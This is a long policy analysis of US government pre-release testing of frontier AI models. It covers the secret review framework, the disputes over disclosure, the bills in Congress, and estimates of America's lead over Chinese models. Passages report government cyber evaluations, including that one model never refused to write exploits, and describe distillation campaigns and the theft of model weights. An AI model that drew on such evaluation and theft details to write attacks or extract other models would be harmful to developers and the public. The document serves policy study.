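Developers have the models and engineers who know how to get the most out of them. A company can decline to share a new model, share it late, or provide only the public version with its safeguards on. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so one refusal would leave a large gap in what the government knows. The government also wants these companies' products for its own staff, as Trump's memorandum of 5 June made clear.

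Officials are trying to depend less on the companies' help. A former federal official told CyberScoop that in earlier tests developers did "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to examine models alone. That would make the results more independent but give developers less control over what officials learn about their products. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

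The government can offer developers classified knowledge of threats, a known timetable, a say in the rules and large contracts. It can also withhold contracts, as it did with Anthropic, or restrict a company's sales abroad. Congress could replace many state laws with one national law. The president can't do that alone, so developers, who want a single rule, have a reason to stay on good terms with lawmakers as well as the White House.

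### What refusing would cost

The order sets no penalty for a developer that withholds its model, so the review is legally voluntary. The practical consequences of refusing depend on how officials would respond, and the best evidence is how OpenAI behaved in June. According to Axios, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government because it hoped to avoid Anthropic's fate. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also made significant changes to the model at the government's request, although it considered the government's demands excessive. It presumably complied because it expected the consequences of refusing to be worse.

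OpenAI waited until its talks with Commerce ended before releasing the model to everyone, which came close to de facto licensing. But this happened before the August framework, which was partly meant to replace such improvised talks with a fixed procedure. OpenAI's later submission of Astra is weaker evidence of pressure. The company had already proposed compulsory testing, so it may have submitted the model because it believed in the process.

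Taking part doesn't guarantee protection from government restrictions either. Officials had examined Anthropic's models before restricting them in June, and the company's cooperation didn't prevent the letter. A developer that refuses therefore gives up less protection than it might think. But it would still lose the chance to learn of a problem privately, while it could fix the model without withdrawing it from customers.

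Customers could make it harder for developers to stay out of testing. Ropes & Gray observes that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the expected standard, so a company that stays out may have to explain itself to clients and insurers. For now, that pressure is weaker because the reviews are secret. A bank that wants to avoid untested models can't tell which ones the government has tested unless developers announce it themselves, as Altman did.

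Refusing a review would also hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have the most to lose from an export restriction because they sell closed models around the world. Developers of open-weight models apparently have no review to refuse, because the framework doesn't cover their models. No leading developer has publicly declined a review since August, but a refusal could easily have gone unnoticed, since neither the developers nor the government has to disclose who took part.

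## The case for public rules and public results

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had shown to AI companies a month earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, led the appeal with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. The signatories included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some details for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process would work (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

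Many groups could sign the letter because it asked only for publication. They disagree about what the rules should be, especially about how much power the government should have over a release.

### Tests that could stop a release

Safety groups tend to want more government testing than the June order provides. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) praised the Trump administration's reported plan to screen frontier models and argued that Mythos had made it necessary to move beyond voluntary, developer-led oversight. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, has long compared AI with medicine, where a company must convince a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it.

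The best argument for public rules is that a test achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June ban, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders settled it by arguing among themselves. No law requires the government or companies to act on CAISI's findings. If Congress gave a testing agency the power to block a release, the people who ran the tests could make the decision, using criteria that developers knew in advance.

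A power to block models would require agreement on which results justify using it. The agency might also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an attack but probably wouldn't notice a useful product that arrived six months late. A law could limit this danger with deadlines, which OpenAI's plan includes, and a right of appeal, which Anthropic's plan includes.

### Secret approval and pressure on speech

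Protect Democracy, a non-profit that challenges what it regards as abuses of presidential power, also wants rigorous testing but objects to letting the White House decide in private. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September to get the framework and its legal basis. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. It fears favouritism and retaliation, and points out that the administration has already punished an AI company for limiting how the government could use its technology.

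The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the new system the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". The order itself bans compulsory licensing, but the phrase describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June fairly well.

The power to delay a model also endangers speech, because an official who has it can ask for changes to what the model tells people. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered ideological bias, so the administration has views on what models should say. OpenAI reportedly changed GPT-5.6 for the government, and Lutnick wanted "alignment" with American interests from Fable 5, though the changes and the alignment may have concerned only protection against hacking.

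In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company, formally or informally, to modify a model, and how officials recorded those requests. A written record would let a court or a journalist distinguish a request to block malware from a request to change an answer about the president.

### Licensing as protection for large firms

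Free-market groups worry that a company's success will come to depend on its relations with officials, which a large developer can better afford to cultivate.

A Cato Institute (2026) article, published in a longer version by Homeland Security News Wire as *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that the secret framework could become as prescriptive as licensing. According to Cato, the framework also fails as a test because an outside evaluation is meant to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound. People may suspect that officials approved a model because its developer had friends in the White House, or blocked one, as they did with Fable 5, because its developer had enemies there.

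Reports differ on how far small companies were excluded. Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. But Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if both reports are right, a start-up could learn the rules only if it was invited, as its larger competitors were.

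Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, could use a published framework to show Congress what a compulsory test should contain, while the free-market Cato Institute could point to how much discretion officials had given themselves.

### What the government has withheld

In September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. The government then agreed with Protect Democracy on a narrower request for documents but released none of them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

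On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, sent Protect Democracy an index of the records it was withholding. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.

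Nearly all of the other 28 records are emails to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, about the trusted partners that officials had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its small group of partners and five weeks before officials finished the framework. OpenAI had said only that it told the government who was taking part. The index suggests that officials were approving partners, at least for some models, and that they started before they had written the rules for doing so.

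Nobody outside the process knows what a company must do to become a trusted partner. This uncertainty affects allies as well as American businesses. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework might prevent developers from sharing models with other governments, which would be a serious problem for UK AISI.

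Critics also object that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Its director has to consult the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. But the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on civil liberties, describes CISA as "in tatters". The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, so CISA may have few people left who could tell the NSA it had made a mistake.

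### The order to stop publishing test results

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", which relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put Trump's new order into effect. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were reportedly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing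 to the president's AI agenda.

Some of the opposition came from Trump's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, supporting the NSA's involvement but asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports helped other researchers and had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. On this view, publishing test results helps the United States compete with China.

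CAISI later resumed publishing. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, but it must have been published or revised later because it gives the developer's stock-market value on 17 July. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The pause in publication therefore lasted several weeks, at least for Chinese models.

The GLM-5.2 report shows how much a government can reveal about a dangerous ability. CAISI asked the model to write working attacks on known software flaws in ten tasks, and the model never refused. On the full set of 41 such tasks, it reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI published these figures and described its methods, but kept some of its other test questions private.

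The report includes Mythos Preview and other American models for comparison, but this doesn't show the public what officials found when they examined an American model before release, or what they asked the developer to fix. UK AISI's work is more visible. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer because it has much less money and staff, or the developers may not have been free to mention its findings.

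### The government's reasons for secrecy

The administration argues that disclosure would help the country's adversaries. In its October letter to Protect Democracy, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that releasing the records could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

This argument is strong for the threshold. If the government published the level of hacking ability that concerned it, a foreign intelligence service would learn what American officials considered dangerous and which models were most worth stealing. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score just below the line. A list of trusted partners could also help spies, because each partner is another place to steal access to the model. The government adds that it compiled the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

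Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers another defence of secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify that a model is safe, so the main value of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming, including new means of attack. That is a good reason for a government to keep the results secret, but it also means that the public shouldn't take a completed review as proof of safety.

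None of these arguments justifies keeping the whole framework secret. A spy gains very little from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal. Cato accepts that some details must be secret, and proposes specific restrictions on those and publication of the rest, including the definition of a covered model. The definition is harder to publish than Cato suggests because it depends on the classified threshold, but the government could still describe the definition in general terms.

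The official explanation has also changed. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which implied that at least some of the material was unclassified. By October the government was withholding the entire framework under several exemptions, including the one for classified information. Officials may have classified it since, or the first official may have spoken imprecisely. A court can ask which happened, though Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

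The Democratic senators think secrecy makes American AI less competitive, because customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. Senator Schiff's office cites an unnamed Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the June ban. If this was Z.ai, as seems likely, the rise is weak evidence for this, because four days after the ban the company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model at the time.

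### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group founded by scientists who worked on the atomic bomb, has proposed two changes that would keep the threshold secret. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that an agency shouldn't both set a standard and check who meets it, because nobody with the right expertise is then able to catch its errors.

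It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already do classified work for the Defense Department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

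The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For instance, a company might qualify because it operates a power grid or maintains software that hospitals use. A rural water company could then see that it was eligible and ask to join. Officials would not need to publish the names of the companies that qualified.

Adding an assessor takes time and money. The federation says this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That should shorten the preparations, but an assessor would still have to run its own tests or check the NSA's. The review might still fit into 30 days if the assessor worked alongside the NSA. If it started only after the NSA had finished, developers would probably wait longer, and the dispute over the review's length would resume.

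The assessors would also be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another centre on the federation's list, has a division that has worked for the NSA for decades. Its researchers could find technical mistakes, but they might hesitate to accuse their main customer of misusing its power. Someone outside the executive branch, such as a judge or a congressional committee, would need to guard against the retaliation that worries Protect Democracy.

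### State laws and bills in Congress

American states have focused on making developers disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, but with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

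None of these laws requires a developer to give its model to the government before release, so they cause little delay. But the public has to rely on what the company discloses or, in Illinois, on an auditor. States also lack the classified knowledge that national-security testing draws on, so they would struggle to run such tests.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would go much further. The Energy Department would run a testing programme for the most advanced models, and developers who deployed one without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score, but the department would later propose to Congress a permanent system that could include licensing. The bill would meet the safety groups' demand for compulsory tests,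 but it wouldn't satisfy people who want public results, since some of the testing would be classified.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is one of two proposals in the House of Representatives that deal with CAISI. It would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, from about $15 million this year including a loan. The House science committee took up the bill in late June. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still decline to cooperate.

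The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre. According to Transformer, one part of the draft would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

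| Measure | Status | Main duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Federal test before release |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House bill | None; strengthens CAISI |
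| Great American AI Act | House draft | Audit by a licensed private body |

The next Congress may take up compulsory testing again. Senator Hassan, the incoming chair of the homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory tests before release, Homeland Security News Wire reports. She will be able to call officials and executives to testify, and could ask how the NSA chooses models for review and, in a closed session, judge whether its answers justify the secrecy. Compulsory tests would require a new law, which Trump could veto.

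### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls that mention a downside of AI safety rules generally still find more support for the rules than for speed. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

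The question didn't mention China, but a June 2024 poll of about 1,000 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, did. Half wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. The cautious option combined testing with an American advantage, so it probably attracted some people who would have chosen differently if testing had meant losing that advantage.

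Both polls came before Mythos and the events of June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's May 2026 poll, which found strong support for testing among Republican voters, is more recent but also comes from a campaign group. Together the three polls suggest a president could require testing without offending most voters. They don't show how many voters would still support testing if they believed a month of it would put China ahead.

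## How much of a lead does testing cost?

A month of testing could put China ahead only if Chinese developers were less than a month behind, or if the test held up American work for much longer than a month. A country's lead is the time between its first model with a given ability and the other country's first model to match it. In most measurements from 2026, the American lead over China is four to eight months.

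### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have made every leading model on this index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Converting a score into a lag in months takes some judgement. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had reached 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind counting from the February model, or 4.4 months counting from the March model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best scores and measure the distance between the lines.

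The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7. OpenAI passed the lower figure in December 2025 and the upper one in April 2026, so the true gap could be three to seven months.

Moonshot has probably been gaining on American developers. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time. The first American model with a higher Epoch score had come out 6.7 months earlier. The same comparison gives 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 in January, 5.0 for K2.6 in April and 4.4 for K3. Each drop is smaller than the margin of error, but all three are in the same direction.

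These gaps are measured on launch day, when they are smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until a developer in China releases a better model.

### Why the measurements disagree

CAISI (2026) found a longer gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April. It put the model about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI's method, which comes from school testing, treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about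 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

How far behind V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so developers couldn't have trained on those. V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but 97% against 100% on school math competition problems.

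The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly steady. But Epoch's scores support CAISI on V4 Pro, putting it just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. A better criticism is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model, since Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index.

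CAISI later found a shorter gap. It reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. For hacking alone, the gap was about four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for leading open-weight models through most of 2025.

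There is no such figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI had only one benchmark for estimating the model's overall cyber score. On that benchmark, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on about half of the 41 tasks.

Measuring a lead in points can give a different result from measuring it in months, even when both figures come from the same group. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. At the usual rate of progress, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The difference between the two estimates presumably comes from how Epoch matches models with each other, and it is about as large as the delays people are arguing over.

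Rankings are even harder to interpret. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Its abilities hadn't changed, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A rank also depends on how many similar models a list includes. Seven American models on Epoch's list scored higher than Kimi K3 on the day it came out.

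The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web-page coding based on people's preferences. But it scored only about 39% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, while some American models scored close to 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

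All these comparisons use the date a model became available, so they leave out models that companies have not yet released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates a public gap of six to seven months. It adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months are a personal estimate, and the public figure relies on Epoch's long-run average, so the combined figure isn't evidence that China has fallen further behind since July.

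| Measurement | Chinese models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, all abilities (July 2026) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, hacking only (July 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, two open-weight models, hacking only (July 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI scores, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
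| ChinaTalk (December 2026) | 6 to 7 months, or 8 to 9 with unreleased models |

### The arithmetic of a delay

Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the three review periods that companies and officials discussed in the spring equal about 0.5 points of progress for 14 days, 1.2 for 30 days and 3.5 for 90 days. When Kimi K3 came out, it was about 5 points behind the best American model. A 30-day wait equals a little under a quarter of that gap, and a 90-day wait equals about two-thirds.

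A delay before release reduces the technical lead only if development stops too. Suppose a company produces five generations of a model a year, or one every 73 days, and each spends 30 days in testing. If the company trains the next model in the meantime, each model comes out 30 days late, but the company still produces five a year.

If the company can't start on the next model until it has released the last one, each generation takes 103 days, and the company completes about three and a half a year instead of five.

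| Length of test | Progress it is worth at 14 points a year | Generations a year if work stops during the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 4.2 |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 2.2 |

If a company stops development during each 30-day test, the loss builds up. A company that would otherwise gain 14 points a year from five model generations would gain about 10 from three and a half. A Chinese developer that started 5 points behind and kept improving by 14 points a year would catch up in roughly 15 months. If the company keeps working during the tests, the 30-day wait leaves publicly available models 1.2 points behind where they would have been, and that gap doesn't grow as testing continues over the years.

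Most real cases would be in between. If the test slowed the company's research by a fifth for those 30 days, each generation would take six extra days, and the company would produce about 4.6 generations a year.

When AI progresses faster, a testing delay of the same number of days takes more points off a developer's lead. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Mowshowitz similarly wrote of Kimi K3 that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

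### Does development wait for release?

Public evidence suggests that testing does little to reduce a lead in AI. If companies hold their best models internally for months, as ChinaTalk reports, they can use them in their own research during that time. This matters more as models get better at AI research, because companies can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

Blocking one model didn't stop Anthropic from releasing others. Government restrictions kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July, but Anthropic still released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Both were probably well advanced before the restrictions began, so we can't tell from the release dates whether the restrictions set back work on later models.

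OpenAI released five generations of models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, between 11 December and 9 July, about one every seven weeks. GPT-5.6 reached the public 77 days after GPT-5.5, and for the last 13 of those days it was limited to a small group of partners while OpenAI negotiated with the government. That wait was noticeable but much shorter than the time between the two models. A full stop in work would do more damage when releases are this frequent. At OpenAI's pace, a company that had to stop for 30 days with each generation would go from about seven generations a year to between four and five.

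The tests themselves can be quick. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after the model's release, and CAISI and UK AISI took a week to evaluate Kimi K3. These tests were partial, and a classified review of an unfamiliar American model would probably take longer. Still, a 30-day limit seems to allow more than a hurried review.

Companies also lose time to their own setbacks. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A test might save more time than it takes if it finds a fault that would otherwise have forced a company to withdraw a model, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

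During a test, the company can keep selling its previous model, so it loses only the extra sales that the new one would have brought. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money from longer delays, but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese developers.

The loss from delayed user data is harder to judge. Customers show a developer what its model gets wrong, and their coding sessions are valuable enough that the Chinese company Xiaomi reportedly collected them to train its own model. A later release delays what the developer learns from customers, but it can still learn from its employees, early partners and users of its previous model.

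Testing could reduce the lead by more than this, most of all if the August framework limits employees' use of a model under review, which would bring a 30-day test much closer to the case in which work stops. A queue for testers could have the same effect. Without either problem, a 30-day test should shorten the United States' lead in products on sale by up to a month and have little effect on its lead in research.

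### What a rival learns from a release

Once a model is on sale, rivals can copy from it through distillation. Delaying release therefore keeps a new model from Chinese developers as well as from customers.

On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from leading American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing rejected the claims, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that distillation is standard practice, but that the agencies made the more specific allegation that developers used unauthorised access to get at restricted abilities. She said the allegations were still contested.

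The most detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. ChinaTalk reports that in February the company attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation, about 13 million of them to the developer MiniMax. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million to a campaign by Alibaba. Even if these counts are accurate, they don't show how much the copying helped the Chinese developers.

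The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed American advantage in computing power, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, that ratio implies a lead of about ten months rather than 13, and distillation would then account for only three or four months. The two ratios may cover different chips and companies. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that direct evidence on distillation is scarce.

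Delaying the release of American models reduces their public lead by less if Chinese developers copy those models. Suppose Chinese models are five months behind and American companies start holding each new model for an extra month. At first, the gap between released models shrinks to four months. But Chinese developers also get each American model a month later. If that makes their own next model half a month late, the gap goes back up to four and a half months. American research hasn't slowed, so the gap between what each side has in its laboratories grows by half a month.

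ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the real American lead and might even widen it. That conclusion depends on how much Chinese developers need the newest models. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 partly from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, but that copying was nowhere near the whole explanation for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, so either Moonshot worked very fast or it relied less on Fable 5 than Mowshowitz suspects.

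Developers have other defences against distillation, so a delay would add less protection. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Hiding the reasoning also works poorly for programming, because the customer has to see the code and the actions the model takes.

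Testing a model before general release only postpones distillation. Restricting the model to trusted partners does more to hinder it, since a Chinese company can't simply open an account, but the developer loses more sales.

### Stolen weights

Theft of model weights could reduce the lead much more than any of the proposed waiting periods. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its weights. In December, The Free Press Journal (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level. That may be enough against criminals, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said it was well below what they needed against a state such as China. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences couldn't stop the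 most sophisticated state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

Stealing a model's weights could close most of the gap in usable ability within days, but Parrack goes a little too far in calling the American lead "functionally illusory" while other countries can steal it. A country that stole the weights would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and its engineers couldn't learn everything they needed to build the next model from the weights alone.

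A government test does not by itself protect a model's weights from theft, and giving testers their own copy creates another place to steal them from. Oversight protects the lead only if it includes a security requirement. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks companies should have to do a lot more on security.

Such a requirement would also delay companies. According to Rosen, they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten their supply chains and restrict what employees can see, which could slow research. If a theft would wipe out a five-month lead and better security would set development back by one month, the security would help the lead on average only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies is in a good position to estimate the chance of theft.

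### How large a lead is large enough?

Dario Amodei would deliberately give up some of the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes making models improve more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His plan calls for permanent evaluators inside each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

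Amodei accepts that the size of their lead limits how much democracies can slow down alone. If they slowed down any more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. For example, ten months at half speed would use up a five-month lead if Chinese developers carried on at full speed.

The current lead is probably too small for what Amodei wants. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, which is longer than any of the measured gaps. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely, which would be just enough for one extra year. Amodei therefore also wants to widen the lead. He supports restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger measures against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s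 3 steps to pace AI development*.

These measures make the global part of his plan harder to achieve. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would ever feel large enough to justify slowing down. Several people Qian met on a visit to Washington said the United States should get further ahead so that it could comfortably slow down. When Qian asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei himself writes that the lead should be "as large as possible".

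Qian argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is about to win, whatever the benchmarks show. They point to its electricity supply, for instance, though more power doesn't help much without advanced chips. They also point to famous researchers who have moved back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

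The reaction to Kimi K3 supports Qian. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks took the model as proof that the United States couldn't risk slowing down through excessive regulation. Yet Mowshowitz pointed out that its early, unofficial Epoch score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

Qian's argument is less damaging to Amodei than to the people in Washington, because Amodei gives a rule for how far to slow down. He says a slowdown must set development back by less than the lead, so even a small lead allows some slowing. He doesn't say how much of the lead to keep in reserve, which matters because the estimates for a single model range from three months to seven. A government that wanted to answer Qian could say in advance how much it would keep and how it would measure the lead.

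Parrack thinks the American lead should be measured in chips rather than months. The advantage in chips is more durable, and it lets a company run more experiments and deploy more AI workers. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. On that estimate, the American developer could work at little more than half speed and still keep pace. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly found that limited access to chips forces Chinese companies to ration their training. Parrack's argument would weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

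Others reject any deliberate delay. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". In his view, a country can win by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or by first reaching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers the chances of doing either.

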